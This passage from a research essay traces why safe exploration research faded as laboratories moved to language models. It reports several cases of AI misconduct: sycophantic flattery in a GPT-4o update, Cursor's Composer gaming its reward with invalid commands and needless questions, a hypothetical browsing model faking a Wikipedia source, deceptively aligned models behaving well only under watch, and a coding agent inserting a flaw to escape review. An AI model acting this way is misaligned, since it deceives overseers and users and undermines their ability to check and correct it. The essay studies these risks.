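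The penalty therefore restrains exploration without forbidding any answer. If the harmful answer scores 5β lower than the others, it becomes 148 times rarer but never impossible. Korbak and colleagues contrast this with a strict rule, such as that a dialogue system must never curse. A designer can express that rule by setting the probability of every text with a curse word to zero and scaling up the rest. But this only defines the target, and the model may still curse while learning to match it.

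The penalty also does not distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. It applies to any unusual answer, whether dangerous or merely original, but not to a harmful answer that the starting model already gave often. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep the text varied and coherent, and to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful. They do not mention protecting anyone from the samples.

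Some of their experiments used a method much like constrained reinforcement learning. They picked a target for the divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it, just as a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier to reach a cost limit. At each update, they changed β by a tenth of the relative error, which they capped at 20%. If the target was 10 and the measured divergence was 15, the 50% error counted as 20%, and β rose by 2%. But the cost in a Lagrangian method measures harm, whereas the divergence measured only how far the model had moved. The target of 10 that they used for cheerful continuations also allows large changes, since it makes a typical answer from the trained model exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under the original.

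The penalty may contribute little even to this restraint. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold.

### The sign error and the people who read the samples

While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people had rated worst. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural language. The researchers had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

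The text was offensive only because it was fluent, which fits the 2016 paper's warning about coherent bad plans. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler halt a training run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line. Their suggestion implies that paid labelers were reading the output as it got worse. If so, samples produced in training harmed people. But a mistaken reward caused that harm, and the model did not need to produce explicit text to learn that people disliked it.

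Human feedback exposes people to unpleasant text even if the code is correct. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors recorded whether each answer contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, or encouraged abuse, terrorism or self-harm. Someone has to see bad answers to rate them, much as the robots in Safety Gym had to keep having accidents to learn what counted as one. The researchers had screened applicants partly for their ability to identify harmful output, and warned that the prompts could include sensitive topics.

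Exploration accounted for only part of this exposure. Most of the answers the contractors compared came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and some came from models trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning step used no human labels. Most kinds of offensive content were too rare in the customer data for Ouyang and colleagues to find significant differences between their models. Contractors may have seen more when they tested the finished models on 1,729 prompts, which the researchers had chosen to include many highly toxic ones. The harm to people who read such material for a living may be serious, but neither team measured it. Better working conditions and automatic filters would reduce it more directly than a new exploration algorithm.

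### WebGPT and the live web

OpenAI gave a language model live access to the internet during training as early as 2021. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting the pages it found. The model read each page as text and replied with one of a few commands: search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find or quote a passage, go back, or stop and write its answer. The program ignored any other output. Because GPT-3 did not know these commands, the researchers first trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser.

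Nakano and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on some versions of the model, allowing between 20 and 100 browsing actions per episode. Unlike an answer that goes only to a reward model, a search query reaches a real company's computers. In a section on the risks of live web access, they wrote that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if the human demonstrators had never done this, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce the trick if the model stumbled on it.

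If a model edited Wikipedia to create a fake source for its answer, it would mislead real readers while still in training, which makes this a hazard of exploration. It would also be reward hacking, because the fake source would earn a reward that the answer did not deserve. Nakano and colleagues judged the risk to be very low. Their model could only send queries and follow existing links, so it could not edit pages directly, and they thought it was far from capable of getting around that restriction. They added that the burden of proving web access safe should rise as models become more capable, "even at train time", and suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

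Nakano and colleagues reached this level of safety by choosing a set of actions in which even the worst one was nearly harmless, so they did not need a new learning algorithm. The 2016 paper describes a similar approach, in which designers let a quadcopter explore only where a mistake could do little damage. The same restriction made it acceptable to use rejection sampling heavily. The best version of WebGPT made 64 attempts at each question, with up to 100 browsing actions in each, and kept the highest-scoring answer. One answer could therefore involve as many as 6,400 browsing actions, and although the program could discard the other 63 answers, it could not undo the visits to websites. This version did not use reinforcement learning, because the researchers found that it added little once they used rejection sampling.

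WebGPT shows that some language model researchers took safe exploration seriously before 2023. The paper discusses it in three paragraphs, which was probably enough for that model.

### Learning from live users

Some developers have since moved part of the training process into their products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI finished releasing the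 update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

The harm here came from the deployed policy. In the procedure OpenAI describes, the model writes responses during training and the company rates them against its reward signals. Users encountered the flattering model only after that training was over. Keeping every training sample harmless would not have prevented the harm, because it came from what the model had learned from the reward. The small trial was closer to exploration, since the company was testing a policy on people to see what it would do, but the model was not learning from the trial while it ran.

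Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does train models on live users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, so a bad suggestion only distracts the programmer for a moment. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. Cursor says this is unusual because most other providers use static datasets or paid labelers. Each round of training needs samples from the newest version of the model, so Cursor has to release that version to users and observe the results, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

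*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor uses the same approach for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for programmers. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version and starts again. It says it can do this as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, edits by the newly trained model were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

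Jackson and colleagues train on real users because they find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Training on real users removes the errors that a simulated user would introduce. Their reasoning is very close to what Ray and colleagues forecast in 2019 about the limits of simulators.

Composer's training went wrong at least twice. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began asking needless questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward function did not penalise it for code it had not written. They noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

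Composer's deployed policy is also the one that explores, so its harms can no longer be clearly attributed to either exploration or deployment. Users received the broken commands and needless questions while the model was learning. The cause was again reward hacking, in the terms of the 2016 list. The known harm was minor, though this is based on the company's own account of its product. Testing each version before release roughly matches the requirement in constrained reinforcement learning that every intermediate policy stay within the limit, but the tests can catch only the failures they measure.

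### Did interest fall when language models took over?

The dates only partly support the explanation that researchers lost interest in safe exploration because training on text removed the hazard. If that were the reason, interest should have fallen as the laboratories turned from simulated agents to language models. But few safety researchers were interested in safe exploration even when OpenAI released Safety Gym, its largest project on the subject, and OpenAI was already applying reinforcement learning to language by then. Ziegler and colleagues had published their work on GPT-2 two months earlier, in September 2019, and Dario Amodei was an author of both that paper and the Safety Gym paper.

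Some of the people who had worked on safe exploration later moved to language models. Nakano and colleagues thanked Alex Ray, joint first author of the Safety Gym paper, for helpful discussions in 2021, and Ray co-wrote the InstructGPT paper in 2022. By then Jan Leike, who had led DeepMind's gridworld project in 2017, was co-leading the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT. RLHF was also adapted to language models. According to Ouyang and colleagues, researchers originally developed it for simple simulated robots and Atari games. These careers suggest that the shift to language models helped end the laboratories' work on safe exploration, though they are too few to establish a trend. They do not explain why there was so little of that work to begin with.

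A bigger problem with the explanation is that simulated agents could not cause harm while exploring either. Researchers still worked on safe exploration in 2017, and university researchers continue to publish new methods that they test in simulation. They expected that someone would eventually train agents in the real world. The laboratories dropped that expectation when language models offered a route to more capable systems that did not seem to require dangerous training.

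The explanation that text-only models had nothing hazardous to explore is largely correct for 2018 to 2023. Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and offline preference training involved no exploration, and RLHF explored by sending text to a scorer. The exceptions were distressing material shown to paid readers, which other measures could address, and a browser with very limited powers. Laboratories that trained language models this way had little practical use for the methods tested in Safety Gym. The explanation accounts less well for researchers' choices, since interest in safe exploration was already low before language models took over, and academics kept working on it even though they faced no hazard themselves.

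It also depends on the model producing only text, which stopped being true once developers trained models to act through tools. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2025), a survey of ways to improve AI agents after pretraining, distinguishes learning from stored data from learning in a live environment, and lists "safe exploration during on-policy RL" among its open challenges.

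## Did alignment researchers fear competent misbehaviour more than mistakes made while learning?

Some leading alignment researchers expected the worst harm to come from competent AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not want. On this view, an agent that breaks things because it is still learning is a smaller problem, and one that shrinks as agents become more capable. Researchers put versions of this view in writing from 2019 onwards. Because of it, safe exploration might have stayed a minority interest even if training had always been hazardous.

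### A model that behaves well in training

By the middle of 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), whose lead author was Evan Hubinger, had set out the fear of competent misbehaviour in detail. It is about trained models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for whatever action best serves some objective. The paper calls this mesa-optimisation. Training selects the model for its score on one objective, such as a reward, but the model may end up pursuing a different one. According to the glossary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's web page on the paper, such a model is "pseudo-aligned" if it appears aligned on the training data but isn't robustly aligned.

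The paper singles out deceptive alignment as particularly concerning. A deceptively aligned model understands the training objective and scores well on it only as a means to its own ends. It does this because, if it revealed a different goal, it could expect training to change that goal.

Suppose an agent would do something terrible if it noticed that nobody was supervising it, but this never happens during ten million steps of training. The agent would earn high reward and commit no safety violations, so none of the measurements in OpenAI's Safety Gym benchmark would reveal the danger. The Lagrange multiplier, which increases only when the algorithm measures a violation, would never increase. By the standards of constrained reinforcement learning, the training run would be perfect. Anyone who thought catastrophe was most likely to happen this way would expect little from better exploration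 algorithms.

### The exchange of December 2019 and January 2020

Within weeks of Safety Gym's release, Hubinger was publicly debating the purpose of safe exploration with other researchers. In an online essay in December 2019, he argued that exploration was fairly easy to make safe under older rules such as epsilon-greedy, where the designer adds random actions to the agent's policy. If the policy is safe without the random actions, the designer only has to provide an environment in which random actions are safe on average, which is an ordinary engineering job. In newer methods such as PPO, a single learned policy both explores and pursues reward, so an engineer can't check the two separately.

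Hubinger was mainly worried about what an agent with its own goal would choose to explore. He imagined an agent that had learned to look for a green arrow in a maze when its designers wanted it to reach the end. In a larger maze, it would explore to find the arrow, but it would have no reason to try both the arrow and the end to find out which its designers meant. Exploration would therefore make the agent more capable without correcting its goal.

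Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Hubinger had mixed up two kinds of exploration. Exploration across episodes comes from an algorithm that people designed, such as epsilon-greedy, to gather varied experience for training. Exploration within an episode is what the policy does to succeed at its current task. For example, OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, would find out how much health a particular monster had in the current game.

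Shah also objected to using the name "safe exploration" for two problems he considered nearly unrelated. In machine learning, he wrote, the term usually means that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. Epsilon-greedy is unsafe in this sense because a random action can take the agent into a trap. Hubinger seemed to be concerned instead with agents that deceive or hurt people by exploring.

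In January 2020 Hubinger answered with a second essay, on what counts as an accidental mistake. Hubinger thought it made most sense to define a mistake from the agent's point of view, as a failure that the agent did not intend and would not endorse. Two other definitions are too broad. Counting any unintended failure would cover most of AI safety, and counting every failure that the training objective would score badly would include every case in which a model fails to cope with a new situation. Hubinger's preferred definition only works for an agent with coherent goals. More importantly, an agent that avoids what it would itself consider mistakes is just a more capable agent, so Hubinger concluded that avoiding them was a capability problem and not really a safety problem.

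The cleaning robot from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows what he meant. A robot that destroys itself with a wet mop while trying to clean the floor has failed by its own standard, and a more capable robot would avoid this. But if the robot has learned to switch off its vision so that it sees no mess, it is doing what it learned to do, and would do it better if it were more capable. A company that wants a useful robot has a commercial reason to fix the first fault but may never notice the second.

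Hubinger thought the existing research was useful, but proposed describing it as improving exploration across episodes. Within an episode, an agent already has a reason to be careful, because a crash lowers its reward. To get exploration across episodes, the designer has to encourage the agent to try things that may lower its reward now but yield useful data later. A self-driving car, for example, might crash to learn more about crashes. On Hubinger's account, safe exploration methods make this kind of exploration less damaging, which matters most when a system learns while in real use. He also wanted researchers to study when exploration improves a model's goal and when it improves only its skill.

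Shah replied that he had been reporting the definition in use, not recommending it. He agreed that it made little sense for powerful AI systems, because it defines mistakes from the viewpoint of an engineer outside the system. But he found it perfectly sensible for existing systems. An engineer who wants to train a self-driving car without any collisions knows what a collision is and can use that knowledge in training. Shah pointed to four papers that did something like this, including work on shielding and human intervention. He then asked for a situation that would count as improving exploration across episodes but not as preventing accidental mistakes, or the reverse. Hubinger couldn't give one, because he doubted that "preventing accidental mistakes" had a clear meaning.

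The two men disagreed mostly about a word, and their priorities were similar. Neither thought the danger of powerful AI would come from accidents a system has while learning.

In the same discussion, Alex Ray, joint first author of the Safety Gym paper, tentatively expected that dividing training into episodes would become obsolete, since people learn without episodes. The two kinds of exploration would then merge, and he was happy to call the result safe exploration. He also doubted that accidents would remain a distinct category. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but engineers also want to avoid movements that slowly wear the arm out. Ray repeated a joke that, with current methods, an agent learns not to run into a wall by running into a wall millions of times. For the time being, he thought, anything that helped agents learn from fewer attempts probably made exploration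 safer.

Hubinger accepted that episodes might disappear but thought it would still matter whether the training process itself rewards the agent for a given piece of exploration. Ray's prediction has held up fairly well in one respect, since Cursor's coding model Composer, which learns from its users every few hours, has no clear line between learning and use.

The exchange consists of a few essays and comments by a handful of people, one of whom had helped build Safety Gym and still valued the work. It shows that some alignment researchers were making this argument at the start of 2020 and could state it precisely, but not how many others agreed or whether anyone dropped a project because of it.

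### Constraints and the specification problem

Before they published Safety Gym, OpenAI's researchers had met a related objection that constraints only shift the alignment problem to the cost function, which a designer can get wrong just as they can a reward. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that constrained reinforcement learning was "not universally regarded as a key component of RL safety". Many safety researchers at the time were instead trying to learn objectives from people, because they expected handwritten specifications to leave out some harmful behaviours and accidentally encourage others.

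Ray and colleagues replied that algorithms could learn costs from people too, and that prohibitions should carry over between tasks. They also argued for keeping rewards and costs apart, because learning algorithms usually need fewer examples when they can exploit a known structure in the problem, such as the division of instructions into "do"s and "don't"s. Ray and colleagues conjectured that agents would therefore learn safety requirements more easily and satisfy them more reliably.

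The reply is a good answer to the charge it addresses, because if people can't write down what they want, learning from their judgements should help with prohibitions at least as much as with goals. But it doesn't address Hubinger's concern. He regarded constraints as part of the training objective, stated slightly differently, and worried that a model might not adopt that objective at all. A deceptively aligned model would obey a learned prohibition during training just as readily as a hand-written one.

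### Google DeepMind's category of mistakes

By 2025 Shah was at Google DeepMind and the first author of its safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider only harms large enough to significantly harm humanity. The systems they have in mind match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the risks into four areas:

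| Area | How the harm arises | Treatment in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to cause harm | Main focus |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | Main focus |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | Out of scope |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Out of scope |

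The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what counts as knowing something, which Shah and colleagues define broadly. A harmful output counts as misaligned if the reason for it lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not state that reason. It is enough that researchers could in principle detect the reason in the model's internal activity. A lending model biased against a minority is misaligned in this sense. A system that tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake, because nobody told it about the funeral. The robot with the wet mop would also have made a mistake, provided that neither the robot nor its training contained the relevant facts about water and electricity.

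Shah and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment. They think it would require a flawed training objective, a model that generalises from it to an unwanted long-term goal, and the ability to plan. They regard flawed objectives as very common and planning ability as very likely to arise. They are least sure about the unwanted long-term goal, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. Researchers had seen models learn the wrong goal but not yet a long-term one, so DeepMind's main worry was still partly a forecast, much as it had been for Hubinger in 2019.

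By contrast, they find it "relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm". They expect the safety engineering that industries already use against human error to work about as well against AI error. Where deliberate attacks are a risk, defences strong enough to stop an attacker should also stop an accident. They allow two exceptions. An AI system doing original research might invent a dangerous technology without realising the danger, and military competition might push governments into using unreliable systems where the stakes are extreme.

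Their first remedy for mistakes is to make AI systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. This is very close to Hubinger's argument that avoiding mistakes is a capability problem. Their other remedies are to keep AI out of extreme-stakes situations, to use shields that check each action before the system carries it out, and to deploy in stages.

This is the clearest support for the view that fear of competent misbehaviour pushed safe exploration aside, because a leading laboratory ranks the two kinds of risk and gives its reasons. The support is less direct than it looks, though. The category covers mistakes made at any time, not only during learning, and the examples are of systems already in use, such as one that advised putting glue on pizza. The plan's threshold of significant harm to humanity also excludes most of what safe exploration researchers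 study, such as a factory arm injuring one worker. Greater capability is also of limited use as a remedy for a learner, since an agent explores because it is not yet capable and may cause harm before it becomes so.

### Worlds with irreversible errors

A few theorists disputed that progress in AI would solve the problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) suggest in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that self-driving cars might crash less often as AI advances, but that safe exploration is a fundamental problem and will not go away so easily.

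Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and may be in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Write V^π for the future reward that the agent's policy can expect from its present situation, and V\* for the most that any policy could expect from there. Both give less weight to distant rewards and are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment,

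V\* − V^π → 0 with probability 1

as time goes on. This is a lenient standard. An agent that has fallen into a pit counts as optimal once it does as well as anything could do in that pit.

The main theorem also depends on a "No Heaven" assumption, that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. Under these conditions, any definable event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of bringing it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left without the power to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the latter incapacitation, because an agent with normal powers in the real world could always find a way to destroy itself. They prove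 a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the optimum only on average.

The proof starts by showing that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose opportunities to carry out some plan keep arising, but the agent carries it out only five times. A second world could be exactly like the real one until the sixth attempt, after which the reward is maximal for ever. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it never makes the sixth attempt in the second world and misses out on permanent maximal reward. This contradicts the guarantee that it approaches the optimum in every computable environment. The agent must therefore try a sixth time, and the same reasoning applies after any number of attempts.

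The plans the agent must keep trying include one that might destroy it. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

The theorem is a strong argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal for learning agents, but nobody has to adopt that goal. One of the three researchers who proved the theorem wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great height. He never tested it, so he could not be asymptotically optimal. A sensible agent can also give up that goal and leave such dangerous actions untested.

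Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. The agent assigns a 25% probability to action 1 giving 1 from the first step. Each step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, so the first step makes up a tenth of the total value. Never exploring is worth 0.5, while trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward will have fallen to 1/103. One more try is then worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent should stop exploring for good.

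The example partly supports Hubinger's side, because an agent that reasons well about its own interests will avoid exploration that isn't worth the risk. But the agent knew in advance how much it stood to lose, and good reasoning would not have protected it if it had been wrong about that.

### Asking for help

In the 2020 exchange, one participant suggested defining safe exploration in terms of regret, the reward an agent misses over its whole lifetime compared with some better policy. If one catastrophe can outweigh everything else, a learner with low regret has to be safe. Later theorists took up this idea and found that low regret is impossible to guarantee without further assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two untried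 actions, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step for ever and the other to a reward of 0 for ever. The agent cannot tell them apart beforehand or undo its choice, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

An agent that cannot learn by trial and error needs some substitute for it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that theorists have often assumed the agent already knows a safe policy, can start again periodically and can observe how much harm its actions do. Cohen and colleagues instead designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, goes further and describes an agent that plans for the worst case. In 2026, Plaut and Liaw proved a theorem that does not assume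 a mentor, which Plaut summarises in his research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*.

| Result | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | A mentor; the agent's initial beliefs allow for the true environment and the mentor's true policy | In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring falls to zero |
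| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | A mentor; enough pessimism | The agent at least matches the mentor, and with probability as high as one likes causes no unprecedented event of a chosen class |
| Help in unfamiliar states (Plaut and colleagues) | A mentor; knowledge carries over between similar states; standard limits on how complex the policies can be | Both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the length of the run |
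| No mentor (Liaw and Plaut) | A safe fallback that earns nothing; rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar; each situation is an independent draw from one distribution | Regret grows more slowly than the length of the run |

Nobody has to define a bad event for the pessimistic agent's guarantee to hold, because the agent avoids everything that has never happened before, including every new kind of disaster. However, Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for the agent unless it considers only very simple models of the world.

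Plaut and colleagues' measure of regret is stricter than asymptotic optimality. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each follow its own path, so an agent that falls into Hell is compared with a mentor who reached Heaven. Their algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help when the current state is too unlike those it has seen. Earlier results of this kind, including one by Kosoy in 2019, assumed a finite number of states, so an agent that ran for long enough could ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many because, they argue, nobody meets exactly the same situation twice.

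Their guarantee tightens very slowly as a run gets longer. The bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in which the agent compares states, so the bound on average regret per step shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Making that average bound ten times smaller takes a run 10,000 times as long with one dimension and 10^22 times as long with ten. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions. Plaut says that the algorithm is not meant for practical use, that it requires a perfect measure of similarity, and that the whole approach "falls apart if no mentor is available".

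All four guarantees hold because the agent can rely on a mentor who already knows what to avoid or on a fallback that is known to be harmless. This agrees with Shah's remark that engineers can make today's training safe by contributing their own knowledge. The theorems therefore do not help when the system knows more than anyone who might advise it, which is the case that worries alignment researchers most.

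Plaut addresses the objection that his method depends on the agent's cooperation. He agrees that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, and he sees an important difference between "trying to be safe and failing" and "not trying to be safe". He proposes using the method while the agent's goals are still forming, and designing the agent to be uncertain about its objective so that it has a reason to ask for help.

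Plaut and his collaborators tested part of this idea in CoinRun, a video game that closely resembles Hubinger's maze. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and ran skilfully to the right-hand wall. They then let agents hand over control to a mentor. Agents did best with two simple rules, asking for help when their preferred action had a low probability and asking at random moments during play. Some more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask. Plaut says all the methods were moderately successful at best. Even so, the experiment applied a method developed for avoiding mistakes to an agent that competently pursued the wrong goal.

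These theorists worked within the AI safety community. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, supported Cohen and colleagues' work, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, known for its research on existential risk, supported the paper on pessimism. Plaut works at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. So some alignment researchers continued to take irreversible errors during learning seriously, although the 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe still described theoretical work on irreversible costs as limited.

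### Competent harm during training

The contrast between a clumsy learner and a competent finished system combines the separate questions of why and when harm occurs. The table illustrates the four possible pairings of answers with hypothetical examples from the literature.

| | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not know that its action is harmful | A robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance |
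| The system skilfully pursues the wrong goal | A browsing model edits Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer | A coding agent inserts a flaw that lets it release code without review |

The 2019 argument compared the top-left cell of the table with the bottom-right and omitted the bottom-left. But a model can be competent before its training ends. A robot in Safety Gym starts out unable to steer, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning after training on a large part of the internet, and may already have learned a great deal about the computers it will use.

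One of DeepMind's own scenarios shows how competent harm could begin in training. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that learns to write software and is rewarded for the number of its changes that developers put into use. It discovers that it can take shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice, and writes tests that are easy to pass. Later, the developers give it more permissions and less supervision, and it inserts the flaw described in the table. The shortcuts start earlier, so if the changes go into real software while the system is learning, the software's users receive bad code before training is over.

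A fully deceptive model might behave impeccably throughout training, which would make the bottom left of the table less important. To do so, it would need a long-term goal and the ability to detect when people are watching. A model that has only learned a trick that earns reward has no reason to wait until after training to use it. Hubinger's reason for setting mistakes aside does not apply to this model either, since exploiting the trick is not a mistake by the standard of the model's own goals. His first essay was about how exploration by a goal-directed model could go wrong. Fear of competent misbehaviour therefore changes which actions during training are worrying, but it is only a weak reason to worry less about training.

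The possibility of competent misbehaviour does cast doubt on some methods from the safe exploration literature. Constrained learning measures harm and trains the agent to produce less of it. With a robot that doesn't understand vases, this should lead to fewer broken vases. A more capable agent might learn to avoid the measurement instead. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may not want to train a system on a monitor's findings, because it could learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it.

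Alignment researchers who fear competent misbehaviour more prefer to treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does, both during training and afterwards. A barrier that can hold a skilled adversary should also stop most of a learner's accidents, but one that keeps a clumsy agent away from known hazards may have gaps that a capable agent can find.

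## Did incentives pull university and laboratory research apart?

University researchers kept working on safe exploration in simulators after OpenAI and DeepMind had largely stopped, perhaps because universities and AI companies reward different research. Neither the harmlessness of text training nor the fear of competent misbehaviour explains this difference.

On this account, university researchers gain by proving theorems or beating known benchmarks on hardware they can afford, and safe exploration lets them do both. Some also work with real robots, which can break things. Companies gain from research that improves or protects their products, and a method for making a simulated robot more careful neither improves nor protects a chatbot.

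The incentives explanation is useful only if it predicts something that the absence of hazards does not. If only hazards mattered, researchers who worked in simulators should also have lost interest in safe exploration. If incentives mattered, those researchers should have carried on, and the companies' safety research should have clustered where it helped their products. A stronger version of the explanation is that university and company researchers became separate communities that could not easily use each other's methods. If so, few people should have worked on both safe exploration and language models.

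### What the companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the three. They kept 80 papers relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each in the one category it fitted best. They also judged whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its systems more useful.

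| Category | Papers | What a company stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback, including RLHF | 31 | Much more helpful models |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Indirect benefits, and an advantage in hiring |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Little, and some remedies could limit useful agents |
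| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable models |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Help with privacy law |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little, and a risk of new regulation |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Some, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | More situations in which to use a model |

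The number of papers in each category roughly follows the incentives. The largest category includes RLHF, which began as a safety technique and turned out to make models much more useful. Interpretability is the main exception, because it came second even though its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may be the reason. They left companies' values out of the rest of their analysis. The same three people also counted the papers and judged the incentives, which weakens the match as evidence.

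Safe exploration is not among the 11 categories, although Delaney and colleagues consulted "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" when they drew up the list. The companies may still have published work on it. DeepMind's 2022 work on agents that learn from human ratings before they act, for example, would fit under the human feedback category. The restriction to large-scale risks also excludes most accidents with robots. The count begins more than two years after OpenAI released Safety Gym, so it cannot show when the laboratories' interest fell.

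By the same three tests, safe exploration would have offered little to a company that made language models. Text training did not endanger the public, so safer exploration would not have protected the company's reputation or its standing with regulators, nor would it have made the product more useful. A company whose training runs could injure people would have strong legal and reputational reasons to make them safer. The laboratories lacked such incentives mostly because text training lacked hazards, so for them the incentive explanation adds little to the hazard explanation.

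A low count can also change quickly. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control, meaning methods that keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, but they expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising. The Google DeepMind papers listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* include two closely related to control, one on whether models can evade monitors and one that tests their capacity for stealth. Companies may also do safety research without publishing it, to keep an advantage over competitors, to keep it from foreign governments or to avoid the work of writing papers.

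### Comparing companies with universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) drew partly on the same dataset but added universities. It compared five companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety or reliability, and divided the credit for joint papers according to how many authors came from each institution.

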